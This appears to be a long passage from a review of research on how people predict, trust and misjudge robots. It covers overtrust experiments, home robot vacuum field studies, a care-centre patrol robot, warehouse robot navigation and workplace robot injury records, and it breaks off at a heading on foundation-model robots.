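People may also not notice that a robot has failed. In pilot tests for the virtual maze, a robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and did not realise it was stuck. The researchers dropped both failures from the experiment because participants took too long to recognise them.

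### When a robot contradicts a person's memory

At home, users may mistake a robot's error for their own. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a video of a family healthcare robot, filmed from the user's point of view. The robot says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 p.m. Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

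In total, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the time the person remembered. One would have skipped the medication, and nine gave other answers. Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust, which is debatable because the video never shows who is right. A stored schedule is often more reliable than memory, and participants were judging a fictional person's memory rather than their own.

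For half of the participants, the robot explained itself when the user questioned it. It gave details from its records and mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. The explanation changed what people thought had gone wrong, and people with different beliefs about what had gone wrong made very different choices.

| Most likely cause, in participants' view | Named it without explanation | Named it with explanation | Chose the robot's time |
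| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's own mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| Someone else changed the settings | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| Fault in the robot | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Clock change | 13% | 6% | 63% |

Nearly half of the people who blamed the robot would still have taken the medication when it told them to. This is the study's clearest sign of overtrust, although some of them may have thought an hour made little difference.

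Wang and colleagues found that the explanation had no significant effect on people's choices, but it may still have had some effect. Support for the robot's time fell by about 10 percentage points, from 69% to 59%, and a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that large. If people's beliefs about the cause determined their choice, the shift in blame should have reduced support by about 15 points.

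A friendlier robot that greeted the user and recalled earlier conversations made no significant difference either. The explanation did give users a reason to check whether a partner or child had changed the schedule, which could prevent a wrong dose even if they believed the robot at first.

### Repeated failures and apologies

A robot that fails once will probably fail again, and people may react differently to a familiar fault than to a new one. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six Tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It could freeze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or fail to close its gripper and carry on as if it had picked something up.

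Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each kind of failure once. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first, so people still thought fairly well of the robot. Further failures did not lower trust much.

Participants who saw varied failures trusted the robot slightly less than those who saw the same failure repeatedly, but the difference was not significant. The varied-failure group also rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, a significant difference that disappeared after the third. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a recurring fault seems confined to one part of the robot, while varied faults make the whole machine look unreliable. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, since only six people saw each kind of failure repeatedly.

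The robot's response mattered more. After one failure it carried on in silence. After another it said that "something might have gone wrong", apologised and asked the participant to fix any problem. After the remaining failure it named the fault, apologised and, if it had misplaced or missed a piece, corrected the mistake itself.

Vague and specific acknowledgements raised trust about equally after the robot misplaced or missed a piece. Neither helped after the robot froze, which many participants mistook for ordinary processing time. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, 84% of participants also reported more trust when the robot admitted its errors.

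When the robot said nothing about its mistakes, some Tangram players were unsure what to do next. One player who saw a misplaced piece said, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Some people had similarly blamed the user's memory for the medication conflict. But the researchers had told all the players beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, which may have made its silence look worse. Players also had to keep taking turns with the robot whatever they thought of it, so their ratings do not show whether they would have relied on it by choice.

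In a virtual office, Robinette and colleagues measured how many people followed a robot in a fire after it had taken them on a detour. An apology or a promise to do better, given right after the detour, did not significantly increase that number. The same messages given during the fire did, and about as many people then followed the robot as followed one that had made no detour. The researchers suspect that a promise about the current situation is more convincing than one about a future situation that may never happen.

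A speech bubble reading "This exit is closer" also worked. That exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants did not check, and none of these messages improved the robot's guidance.

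## Does daily contact at home or in care correct the errors?

Most of the people who followed faulty robots in experiments met the robot only once, whereas an owner can watch a robot vacuum cleaner get stuck under the same lamp every day for months. Daily contact corrects many mistakes, mainly those that leave a mess. Mistaken ideas about what the robot senses last longer. In a care centre where researchers tested staff repeatedly, staff became more confident but no more accurate.

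### What owners learn

For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and followed them for six months. Before delivery, the households drew plans of their homes and marked where they expected the robot to clean, and all of them marked the entire indoor area. They also expected to do very little themselves. Six participants who had never heard of robot vacuum cleaners relied on films, and expected the robot to have abilities such as detecting dirt from a distance.

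Owners began testing the robot on the first day. They tried it near stairs and door thresholds, and parents put their own feet under it to see whether it was safe. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) reports similar behavior in nine households in Switzerland. People let the robot bump into a foot before they dared to touch it with a hand, and some set it on a table to see whether it would drive off the edge.

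These small experiments are an informal kind of forward simulation, and the owners see the result immediately. The owners also chose sensible questions, such as whether the robot would fall down the stairs. But testing the robot on an adult's foot is a poor way to find out what it would do to a baby's fingers.

Owners learned more from accidents. In the first weeks, the American robots broke a full-length mirror, swallowed toys and damaged furniture, and owners took steps to prevent a repeat. One man in the Swiss study often came home from work to find his robot stuck. Each time he found the cause and fixed it, and after a week he could leave the robot to clean alone. His conditions for learning were nearly ideal, because he could see the failure, find the cause and check his remedy the next day.

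By the end of the American study, many owners were running the robot in one room at a time. One household that had marked all three floors was using it only in busy areas such as the kitchen and living room. *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), which describes the methods of the same study, reports that routines settled after about two months and changed little afterwards.

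Owners in the Swiss study also became less enthusiastic. Fifteen people rated the robot five times on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating of its impact on the household fell from 4.2 just after the first use to 2.8 at six months. Their average rating of its intelligence fell from 4.2 at two weeks to 3.3 at six months, although the changes in that rating were not statistically significant. Inflated expectations probably did shrink, but people may also rate a robot lower because they have grown bored with it. Neither research team tested how accurately owners could predict what their robot would do.

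The people who used the Swiss robots most seem to have been the least impressed. Women accounted for 67% of the recorded uses, and they rated the robot's intelligence at 3.4 on average, against 4.5 for men. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with the reasons people gave. Men mentioned that the robot could detect obstacles and recharge itself, while women pointed out that it didn't see where the dirt was.

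Fink and colleagues' Swiss study offers only weak evidence that realistic expectations help people keep using a robot, because each group had just two or three households. The three households that adopted their robot had started with the lowest expectations (4.5 on average), and the two that gave up had started with the highest (5.7). But in one of the two that gave up, the father had a background in robotics, and Fink and colleagues considered his expectations more realistic than anybody else's.

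### What they kept getting wrong

American owners forgave the early accidents because they thought the robot was still learning its surroundings. These Roombas could not map a home, so they could not have learned much. If the accidents became rarer, that was probably because the owners had learned to pick up the cables and fold the rugs, but an owner could easily credit the robot.

Owners in the Swiss study tended to imagine the robot cleaning as they did, passing over each spot once, only faster and better. In about a third of 141 recorded uses, it ran for 15 minutes or less, because people often switched it off before it had finished. An owner who stops it early because she expects one pass to be enough sees a half-cleaned floor, and may well conclude that the robot cleans badly rather than that she misunderstood how it works.

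Owners also avoided situations that could have tested their beliefs about the robot. A 71-year-old woman feared that it would leave marks on her Persian carpets, so she ran it only in the kitchen. Bathrooms accounted for 35% of the uses of ordinary vacuum cleaners but only 2% of the uses of robots, because people worried that wet spots would damage the machine. They may have been right, and caution is reasonable when a wrong guess could ruin a carpet or an expensive robot.

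Owners found breakdowns especially hard to interpret. When one American participant's Roomba stopped working, the researchers asked her to try fixing it herself first, to see how owners coped. She replied angrily that every household must have received a robot "preprogrammed to fail", but the researchers had deliberately left the robots unmodified. Sung and colleagues say that faults often came from poor maintenance, which builds up slowly and out of sight.

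Technical problems also became more common between the second month and the sixth. An owner who has learned to predict a clean, new robot may therefore be wrong about what it will do once its brush clogs. She may also be paying less attention by then. As the study went on, participants found it harder to recall how they used the robot, and one compared it to her refrigerator.

In *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, Rueben, Klow and colleagues built a robot that stored people's shoes during a yoga class, and changed the robot's rules every two weeks to see how quickly people caught up. They held 28 interviews with six participants over six weeks. Participants differed in how fast they revised their mental models to predict the robot better. They experimented with the robot, borrowed ideas from machines they already knew, and assumed it could sense from places where it had no visible sensor.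 They also had to judge whether it was autonomous or remotely operated.

Six people in a yoga class are too few to show how common these errors are, and Rueben and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses. But the robot was a plain shoe rack on wheels, with no face or human shape, and people were still guessing what it could sense after repeated contact. The changing rules also resemble a problem owners may face when a software update alters how their robot behaves.

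### Homes that suit the robot

Owners can make a robot easier to predict without understanding it better, by removing whatever it handles badly. Owners in Atlanta put a book under a lamp that the robot kept trying to climb, and cut the tassels off a rug. Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021), in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, found larger alterations in Denmark. They studied 27 people in 24 households. Twenty-one of the households already had robot vacuum cleaners, mops or lawnmowers, and the other three borrowed a robot for ten days.

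Indoors, some of the Danish owners removed door thresholds, fixed furniture to the walls or bought longer legs for the sofa. All 13 households with a robot lawnmower changed their gardens at least a little. They sank trampolines into the ground, removed flower beds, replaced grass with tiles, or put up fences to stop the mower from falling into a lake. One couple who had only borrowed a robot began to check door thresholds when they looked at apartments.

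Such changes prevent accidents, but the owner's predictions now depend on the home staying that way. One household forgot to clear the lawn, and the mower destroyed a towel and broke down. Another owner never ran the vacuum cleaner while out because the children might have left things on the floor. This owner knew what the robot would do with a toy but couldn't predict the state of the children's rooms.

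People had also misjudged how much work they would have to do. Most had expected to spend some time setting up the robot, but some were surprised by how often they had to clear the floor and maintain the machine. The robots cleaned or mowed more often than people had by hand, so these chores were more frequent too. Nobody in the study thought the robot wasn't worth the work. However, the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, which presumably have few members who have given up on their robots. In the Swiss study, only three of nine households made the robot part of their routine.

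In 17 of the 20 Danish households with more than one person, one person was in charge of the robot. The other members had little to do with it, and in two homes they called or texted the person in charge to have it started. So even after years with a robot, a partner or child may know hardly more about it than a visitor does. The field studies mostly rely on whoever uses the robot or answers the questions, so they may overstate how much a household has learned.

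### A patrolling robot in a care centre

Gebellí and colleagues tested what people knew about a wheeled robot in a rehabilitation unit that mainly served elderly patients. The robot worked around the clock for five weeks, travelled more than 78 kilometres and entered patients' rooms 7,656 times. It checked for people lying on the floor, people standing alone and doors that should have been open. It sent alerts, each with a picture, to the staff's phones. A nurse could press "I handle it" to take responsibility for an alert, and afterwards recorded whether it had been true or false. During some alerts, the nurse could also press "explain me more".

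Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants completed 105 questionnaires in total. They answered the same six multiple-choice questions before a hands-on tutorial, straight after it and then once a week. Nineteen completed the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial. The table gives their objective understanding (correct answers) and subjective understanding (how sure they were of their answers), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

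| Score | Before tutorial | After tutorial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective, features the tutorial explained | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Subjective, features the tutorial explained | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Objective, features it did not explain | 0.24 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Subjective, features it did not explain | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial clearly taught staff something, but minutes later they still got more than half of the answers wrong on the points it had covered. Each question had five possible answers, so someone choosing at random would average 0.20.

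Those points were also very narrow, because the score for explained features comes from two questions, both about what happens when somebody presses "I handle it". The rise from 0.13 to 0.42 is therefore evidence that staff learned about a button in a phone app, but it is little evidence that a tutorial helps people predict how a robot will move or what it can sense.

More worryingly, after a session with the robot, staff felt they knew more about features nobody had explained to them, such as how it detects a standing person.

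Gebellí and colleagues then looked at what happened as staff used the system, comparing scores from 67 weekly questionnaires with the number of hours each person had been logged in to the app. By working beside the robot, staff could learn what it did after a closed-door alarm and what to do when something blocked its path. They could learn how it detected standing people or closed doors only by asking for an explanation.

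| Correlation with hours logged in | Features staff could learn | Features staff could not learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective understanding | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Objective understanding | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.40 |

People who had used the system more felt they understood its features better, including those they had no way to learn about. They were not significantly more accurate about the features they could learn about, and they were less accurate about the others.

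Comparing staff by how long they had worked beside the robot showed a weaker version of the same pattern. On features that staff could learn, those with up to a week beside the robot scored 0.30 for objective understanding, and those with at least a month scored 0.37. On the other features, the scores were 0.20 and 0.17, about what random guessing would give. None of these differences was significant, and neither were the rises in subjective understanding.

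Staff learned little in a month about behaviour they could have observed, probably because the robot mostly worked without them. A nurse who receives a closed-door alarm is likely to be in another room and may arrive too late to see what the robot does next.

### Why confidence grows anyway

Users keep a wrong belief about a robot as long as it leads them to expect the same behavior as the right one. A nurse who thinks the robot looks for door handles sees her belief confirmed every time the robot correctly raises an alarm about a closed door.

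Each success also makes the robot more familiar. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that familiarity raises people's confidence in general, including about things they have only imagined. The reasons staff gave for their answers support this. As the weeks passed, they increasingly cited "using the robot" as the source of knowledge they had earlier attributed to the tutorial. Many also chose "I guess it" as the reason for answers they rated as moderately certain.

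Staff using this system also got more feedback about false alarms than about missed falls. A false alarm brought a nurse to a room where nothing was wrong, and she recorded the mistake. If the robot overlooked a patient on the floor, no phone rang, and staff would discover the error only if they found the patient themselves and realised that the robot had already been there. A nurse could therefore learn a lot about false alarms and still be too confident that the robot would catch every fall. The researchers did not measure whether staff relied on the robot too much or whether any patient was harmed as a result.

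Missing feedback explains why accuracy did not improve, but does not by itself explain why heavier users were less accurate. Gebellí and colleagues had not expected this, and think the robot's real behaviour may have been counterintuitive. Newcomers may guess more or less at random and sometimes be right, while experienced users settle on the answer that sounds most natural. If that answer is wrong, experienced users score below chance.

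The fall could also come from how the researchers sorted the answers. When a user had pressed "explain me more" and read a relevant explanation, the researchers moved her answer to the group of features she could learn. Heavy users had more chances to press the button. Those whose answers stayed in the other group may have been the least curious, in which case the average could fall without anyone's understanding getting worse.

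Other weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain:

- The 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, so the answers were not independent. If each of the 31 had counted only once, a correlation of −0.40 would still pass the usual significance test, but the 0.30 for subjective understanding would not.
- Shifts and holidays meant that only about 15 people answered in each round, and not always the same ones.
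- Six questions are very few, and once the researchers had divided them up, some scores depended on just two.
- Staff could see the same questions up to seven times, and may have become surer of an answer simply because they had given it before.
- Hours logged in to an app are a rough measure of use, since a phone can stay logged in while its owner does something else.

The tutorial result also rests on very few questions, but it compares the same 19 people immediately before and after one session, so changing shifts and log-in hours do not affect it. Here too, participants felt they understood some features better although nobody had explained them.

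### Newer robots, few tests

Researchers have since put more capable robots into homes and care settings, but they have rarely checked people's predictions. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that few studies of robots in public places follow the same people across encounters, and that much of this research predates robots that use large language models to converse.

For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers left an autonomous reminder robot with eight families for about four days. Before speaking, the robot moved into position, took a picture and checked whether the moment was suitable. The exit interviews covered the families' impressions, their responses to the robot and the improvements they wanted. The researchers did not ask families to predict when the robot would speak and when it would stay silent, although this would have been easy because each family had a written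 plan of what the robot would do.

Not everyone grows more confident with use. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over several weeks and could let it ask bystanders to move. Two grew more confident as they got used to its movements and descriptions, while two others stayed at the same level or became less confident in the third week. One participant at first refused to let the robot speak for them, but later let it do so selectively in noisy places. This change in preference may or may not reflect better predictions of what the robot will do.

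*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) is designed to test this more directly. Professional and family carers of older adults teach tasks to a pair of robot arms in a house built for research. One group first spends a visit practising how to teach the robot, while the other skips that visit. Both groups then teach it with feedback on two later visits, and the researchers compare how well people expect the robot to perform with how well it does. Making the same comparison in an ordinary home would require a record of the robot's failures. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends keeping such a record from the start and including missed dockings, lost network connections and the time the robot takes to recover.

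People must also come back often enough to learn anything. Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Coffees*, installed a talking robot barista in an English housing complex for people over 50 and offered residents a free coffee every day for five weeks. Of the 32 people who used it, 23 did so only once. One person got no coffee because they took the cup away too early, a clear correction but useful only if they tried again.

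## What do warehouse workers misjudge, and what do injury records show?

Unlike residents, who can stop using a robot barista, warehouse workers may have to share the aisles with mobile robots for years if their employer buys them. Workers who have done so mostly ask for robots that move predictably. Accident reports show one reason why, since people have died when a stationary machine started moving again. But many recorded injuries did not involve a wrong prediction about what a machine would do.

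### Why robots stop and turn for no visible reason

An autonomous mobile robot carries a map of the building and finds its position by comparing the map with what its sensors detect. Its software then searches the map for a route to the destination, choosing mainly by length but often adding penalties for narrow gaps or busy aisles. A second program turns the route into steering and speed, and recalculates many times a second as people and carts appear. If something blocks the way, the robot may steer around it, wait, or search the map for another route.

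A small change can make a robot switch routes. Suppose the route through one aisle scores 40, the route through the next aisle scores 42, and the robot takes the route with the lower score. A pallet that adds 3 to the first route's score makes the second route's score lower, so the robot turns around. A worker behind the robot may not be able to see the pallet, and the turn then looks pointless to him.

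Most of these robots also have a separate safety system that stops them when something comes too close. How close is too close depends on the speed, because a faster robot needs more room to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes and $a$ is how hard it brakes. With invented but plausible values of 0.2 seconds for the delay and 1 m/s² for the braking, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs about 1.4 metres to stop, and one moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 0.2 metres. Someone standing a metre ahead would make the fast robot brake to a stop, but the slow one would keep coming. A person who doesn't know the rule would see the robot do opposite things in what looks like the same situation.

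Fraune and Knepper write in *But Where Are You Going?!* that an emergency stop typically overrides any considerate movement the engineers had planned. The robots they describe, in Amazon's warehouses, sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects and slowed or stopped unnecessarily. Restarts are just as hard to interpret, because a robot may set off when an obstacle has gone, when it has finished waiting or when it has a new job, and all three look the same to someone in the aisle.

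### What Amazon's workers asked for

Fraune and Knepper combined five small studies of robots that move carts through areas where people do the same job.

| Study | Participants | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focus groups | 24 workers, half of whom had worked near the robot | Discussed how people and robots should pass each other |
| Observation | One researcher | Worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present |
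| Turn-signal experiment | 16 people | Followed and approached a robot that signalled with lights |
| Walk among Proteus robots | 8 workers; 3 managers in a separate discussion | Walked past three to six robots, saying what they noticed |
| Acting exercise | 20 workers and managers | Played the parts of robots and people meeting in aisles |

How workers moved around on the shift without robots helps explain the complaints about robots. Walkways were often only 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, and a full cart took up nearly all of that. Workers followed unwritten rules. For example, someone with empty hands made way for someone with a load. They decided who would pass on which side by looking at each other and at the space available. They were trained to use voice and hand signals at intersections but rarely did, because they could usually guess where a colleague was going from what he was pushing.

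A robot that doesn't follow these rules is hard to pass. Workers wanted it to drive in straight lines, keep a constant distance from the wall, never reverse suddenly, and behave the same way whether or not they were in a hurry. They also wanted to know where it was going, and one suggested a sign on its back with the number of its destination. Corners worried them most, since a heavy cart takes time to stop. Many asked for turn signals, beeps or some other way to tell that the robot had noticed them.

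Some workers drew the wrong conclusion from the robot's movements. When it stopped for no apparent reason, one participant said, "It stopped abruptly, which means it has good braking," and thought it could probably stop for a person. He had seen that the brakes worked, but he didn't know what the robot could detect. A robot may brake for a reflection and still miss someone stepping out from behind a shelf.

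Others underestimated the robots. In the acting exercise, most people assumed that the robots were too simple to take humans into account, and were willing to adapt to them. They asked for the right of way only after the researchers suggested that the robots might become smarter. Fraune and Knepper think this may be because warehouse workers are used to machines that cannot adjust to people. Underestimating a robot in this way is usually safer than overestimating it, as new owners of robot vacuum cleaners did.

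Fraune and Knepper rank motion as the robots' most important feature, mainly because it came up across the studies and because workers used it to judge whether a robot was safe and what it would do next. In the turn-signal experiment, participants commented on motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature except the lights, which the researchers kept asking about.

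The ranking is plausible but not very well supported. The researchers picked out the findings about motion from studies with various purposes, so motion was bound to feature in all of them. Only one person sorted the comments into topics, and people who have just walked around a moving robot will talk about how it moves. The number of comments is also a poor guide to which mistakes are dangerous. The Fraune and Knepper recommendations come from what workers said they wanted, and the researchers had not yet tested them on the robots. The researchers acknowledge that people may dislike what they asked for once they have it.

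Colruyt Group, a Belgian supermarket chain, tried changing how its warehouse robots looked. In *Introducing Robots in a Warehouse*, Kacafirkova, Elprama and colleagues (2025) compared a plain robot with versions that had a name, eyes or a display. They observed and interviewed workers and tried to survey them at intervals, but the workers were too busy in peak season and the robots had technical problems. The study was about whether workers accepted the robots, and workers may well accept a robot with a name more readily without predicting any better where it will turn.

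Early interview findings in *From Implementation to Acceptance* suggest that bad experiences in a test phase can make warehouse workers sceptical of mobile robots or lead them to reject the robots completely. A worker who saw an early version get stuck may keep expecting too little of a later one.

### Speed, corners and shelf height

Corners also mattered in a more controlled experiment by researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and Texas Tech University. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026) put 56 people, with an average age of about 25, in a virtual warehouse projected onto three walls and the floor. All of them had done some relevant work, such as in a stockroom, but only nine had experience with robots.

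In each trial, the participant walked to a shelf, picked up a virtual box and loaded it onto a robot that had driven to the same spot. The robot moved at one of three speeds and carried shelves that were 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres high. The way to the box was either straight down the aisle or around the end of a shelf. Everyone completed all 18 combinations in random order and rated their surprise after each one, from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

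| Robot's speed | Average surprise, straight path | Average surprise, curved path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.28 | 1.72 |

Only the fast robot on the curved path stood out, including for fear, which averaged 1.29 for that combination and at most 1.10 for any other. Shelf height had no significant effect on surprise, fear or trust, although the tallest shelves made the work more tiring.

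Haney and colleagues think the curve mattered because people could see less of the robot. This fits the Amazon workers' worries about corners. But the curved path also took longer to walk, and the researchers did not track where people looked. They recommend straight approaches where possible and suggest that 1.0 m/s may be a good speed for this kind of work. On the curved path, people trusted the robot most at that speed, but the differences between speeds were small, and average trust was above 90 out of 100 at every speed.

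Participants' greatest distance from the robot averaged 2.4 metres when it was slowest and 2.1 metres at the other two speeds. They probably got further from the slowest robot because they walked faster than it drove, though the extra distance could be mistaken for wariness. Brooks and Szafir's method of inferring beliefs from people's paths would have to allow for this difference in speed.

Participants' surprise was low throughout and fell with practice, as expected when a robot goes to the same spot every time and cannot hurt anyone. The experiment is decent evidence that a fast robot coming around a corner startles people more than a slow one. It cannot show how often people would step in front of a real robot, and nobody asked participants to predict what the robot would do.

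### What the injury counts include

Injury records cover real robots, but the cases involving them are hard to find. The standard US codes for the source of an injury had no separate category for robots in the years the main studies cover. So researchers searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" or "driverless" and read through the results.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the main count of deaths, using a national census of fatal injuries at work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analyses severe injuries that employers had reported to the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of injuries, many of them minor.

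| Record | Total | Involving mobile robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US deaths at work, 1992–2017 (Layne) | 41 deaths | 7 (17%) |
| Severe injuries reported to OSHA, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | 77 accidents | 23 (30%) |
| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | 1,076 claims | 64 (6%) |

Most of the robots in the injury reports were stationary, typically factory arms. According to Sanders and colleagues, the injuries from stationary robots were mainly severed fingers and broken bones in the head and torso, while those from mobile robots were mainly broken bones in the legs and feet. Mobile robots may have a larger share of the severe injuries simply because those reports are more recent.

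The totals depend heavily on what researchers count. *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports that NIOSH identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who also works at NIOSH, later found only 41 over a period two years longer, presumably because he used a stricter definition. He thinks even his figure is probably too low, partly because his search left out terms such as "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot).

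The severe-injury reports leave out much more. OSHA requires the employers it covers to report amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that lead to a hospital admission. The data therefore exclude workers who break a toe but aren't admitted, and workers who jump clear without being hurt.

In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped, which is reasonable, but they could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable figures for the number of workers. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic temporarily closed many factories.

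Only four of the 1,076 claims in the Ohio data came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. This is not evidence that warehouse robots are safe, because most very large employers insure themselves and are not in the database. A company the size of Amazon could have many injuries without adding a claim.

Many of the Ohio injuries did not come from misjudging what a robot would do. About a fifth (222) were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, and 114 were falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so it was unlikely to surprise anyone by moving. These groups may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total.

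The number of claims is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. Six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work accounted for about half of the $8.3 million in costs. A safety measure could prevent hundreds of bruises without preventing most of the harm.

### Machines that were only waiting

Individual accidents give a better idea of what people may have been thinking. In 2015, a driverless forklift in a Washington State warehouse sounded an alarm because something was in its way. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes what investigators believe happened next. A 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensor could not detect him, to remove a piece of plastic. Once it was gone, the forklift automatically resumed its work, and the forks came down and killed him.

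If he thought the forklift would stay put, he made a fatal error. He was right that it had stopped and about why, and he may have seen many similar stops end harmlessly. The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstruction. He may never have learned this, or he may have known it and taken a shortcut. A sensor covering the space under the forks might have saved him either way, so a wrong prediction was probably only one of several causes.

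An Ohio worker made a similar move with less serious results. He reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel turned and ran over his hand.

Layne's data suggest that such accidents are typical of deaths involving robots. Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Of the 17 where the type of maintenance is known, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One man had climbed on top of a robot to look for his tools when the machine started its next cycle. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

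People often approach a robot because it has stopped, and a stopped robot looks much like one that is switched off. Nearly all the experiments on predicting robots test people who are watching one at work. None of the experiments described so far tested whether people can predict what a robot will do once someone clears whatever is blocking it, although the care-centre staff did answer questions about how their robot responded to obstacles.

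Some victims misjudged where the danger was. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 1985) described an early robot death in which neither the operator nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised that the robot's back could swing close to a fixed pole and crush anyone in between. The safeguards were also at fault, since they were probably better at preventing people from entering by accident than on purpose. The agency called this the first documented robot death in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, so the agency had evidently missed an earlier death.

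Some sudden movements have causes other than a wrong idea about the robot. Schoonover and colleagues also describe a man who was operating a remote-controlled demolition robot and moving its power cable when he knocked the controller on his waist against the machine. The robot drove forward and pinned him to a wall. He may have understood the robot but not noticed that he was giving it a command.

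*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) covers many more cases, sorting 303 accident reports into seven types. "Unexpected activation" accounts for more than 60% of the accidents. This is the strongest sign that wrong predictions matter, but the label could cover very different events. A worker may wrongly assume that a machine is off, a colleague may press the start button, or a fault may set the machine moving. Knowing how the robot normally behaves would not have helped in the last two cases, although cutting the power first would have.

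Even if a wrong prediction came before 60% of accidents, nobody could say how dangerous wrong predictions are. The missing figure is how often people predict wrongly and nothing happens. The relative risk of a wrong prediction compared with a right one is

$$\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{harm})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{harm})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

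If 60% of accidents follow a wrong prediction, the first fraction on the right is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. A wrong prediction is then about 150 times as dangerous as a right one if workers predict wrongly in 1% of their encounters with robots, but no more dangerous if they predict wrongly in 60%. Accident reports can't be used to work out how often workers predict wrongly, because they include only the encounters that ended in accidents.

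It is also impossible to tell whether mobile robots are safer than the forklifts they replace without knowing how many hours people spend near robots. A count of near misses would help if workers reported them consistently. Otherwise, a warehouse that encouraged reporting would look more dangerous than one that discouraged it.

### Injuries from working faster

The largest effect of warehouse robots on injuries may come from the work they leave for people. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses. Injuries severe enough to make people miss work were 40% less common with robots, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). But less serious injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, rose by 77%, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones,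 Study Finds*. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

The robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains the drop in severe injuries. The rise in minor injuries seems to come from higher productivity targets and more repetitive work. A worker who strains her shoulder by picking items faster has not misjudged a robot, so understanding how it plans its path would not have prevented the injury.

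Amazon's own figures are more favourable. They show lower rates at its robotic sites in 2022, both of injuries serious enough to record and of injuries that caused lost working time. The lower rate of lost-time injuries agrees with the study, which found a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in minor ones. The lower rate of recorded injuries could also be compatible with the study if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of the total beforehand, because the fall in severe injuries would then outweigh the rise in minor ones. However, Amazon's comparison covers one year, and its robotic sites may differ from the others in many ways besides the robots.

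Deadlines could also make people worse at predicting what robots will do, since someone rushing around a corner with a heavy cart has less time to look. The injury totals cannot show whether this happens, because they combine robot collisions with other injuries, such as sprains at a packing table.

### Homes and public places

All of these records are about people at work. Severe injury reports come from employers and compensation records cover employees, so neither would include a child cut by a robot mower in the garden or a shopper knocked over by a humanoid.

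A broken mirror and a shredded towel appear in the household studies, but these studies are far too small to measure the risk of injury. A single incident in a home or shop is hard to interpret unless someone investigates it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues propose a framework for investigating accidents with social robots as rigorously as air and rail accidents. With a robot like NEO, an investigator would first have to establish whether the software or a remote operator was in control. The injured person may not know, and a video of the accident would probably not show it.

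## Why is a robot run by a foundation model harder to predict?

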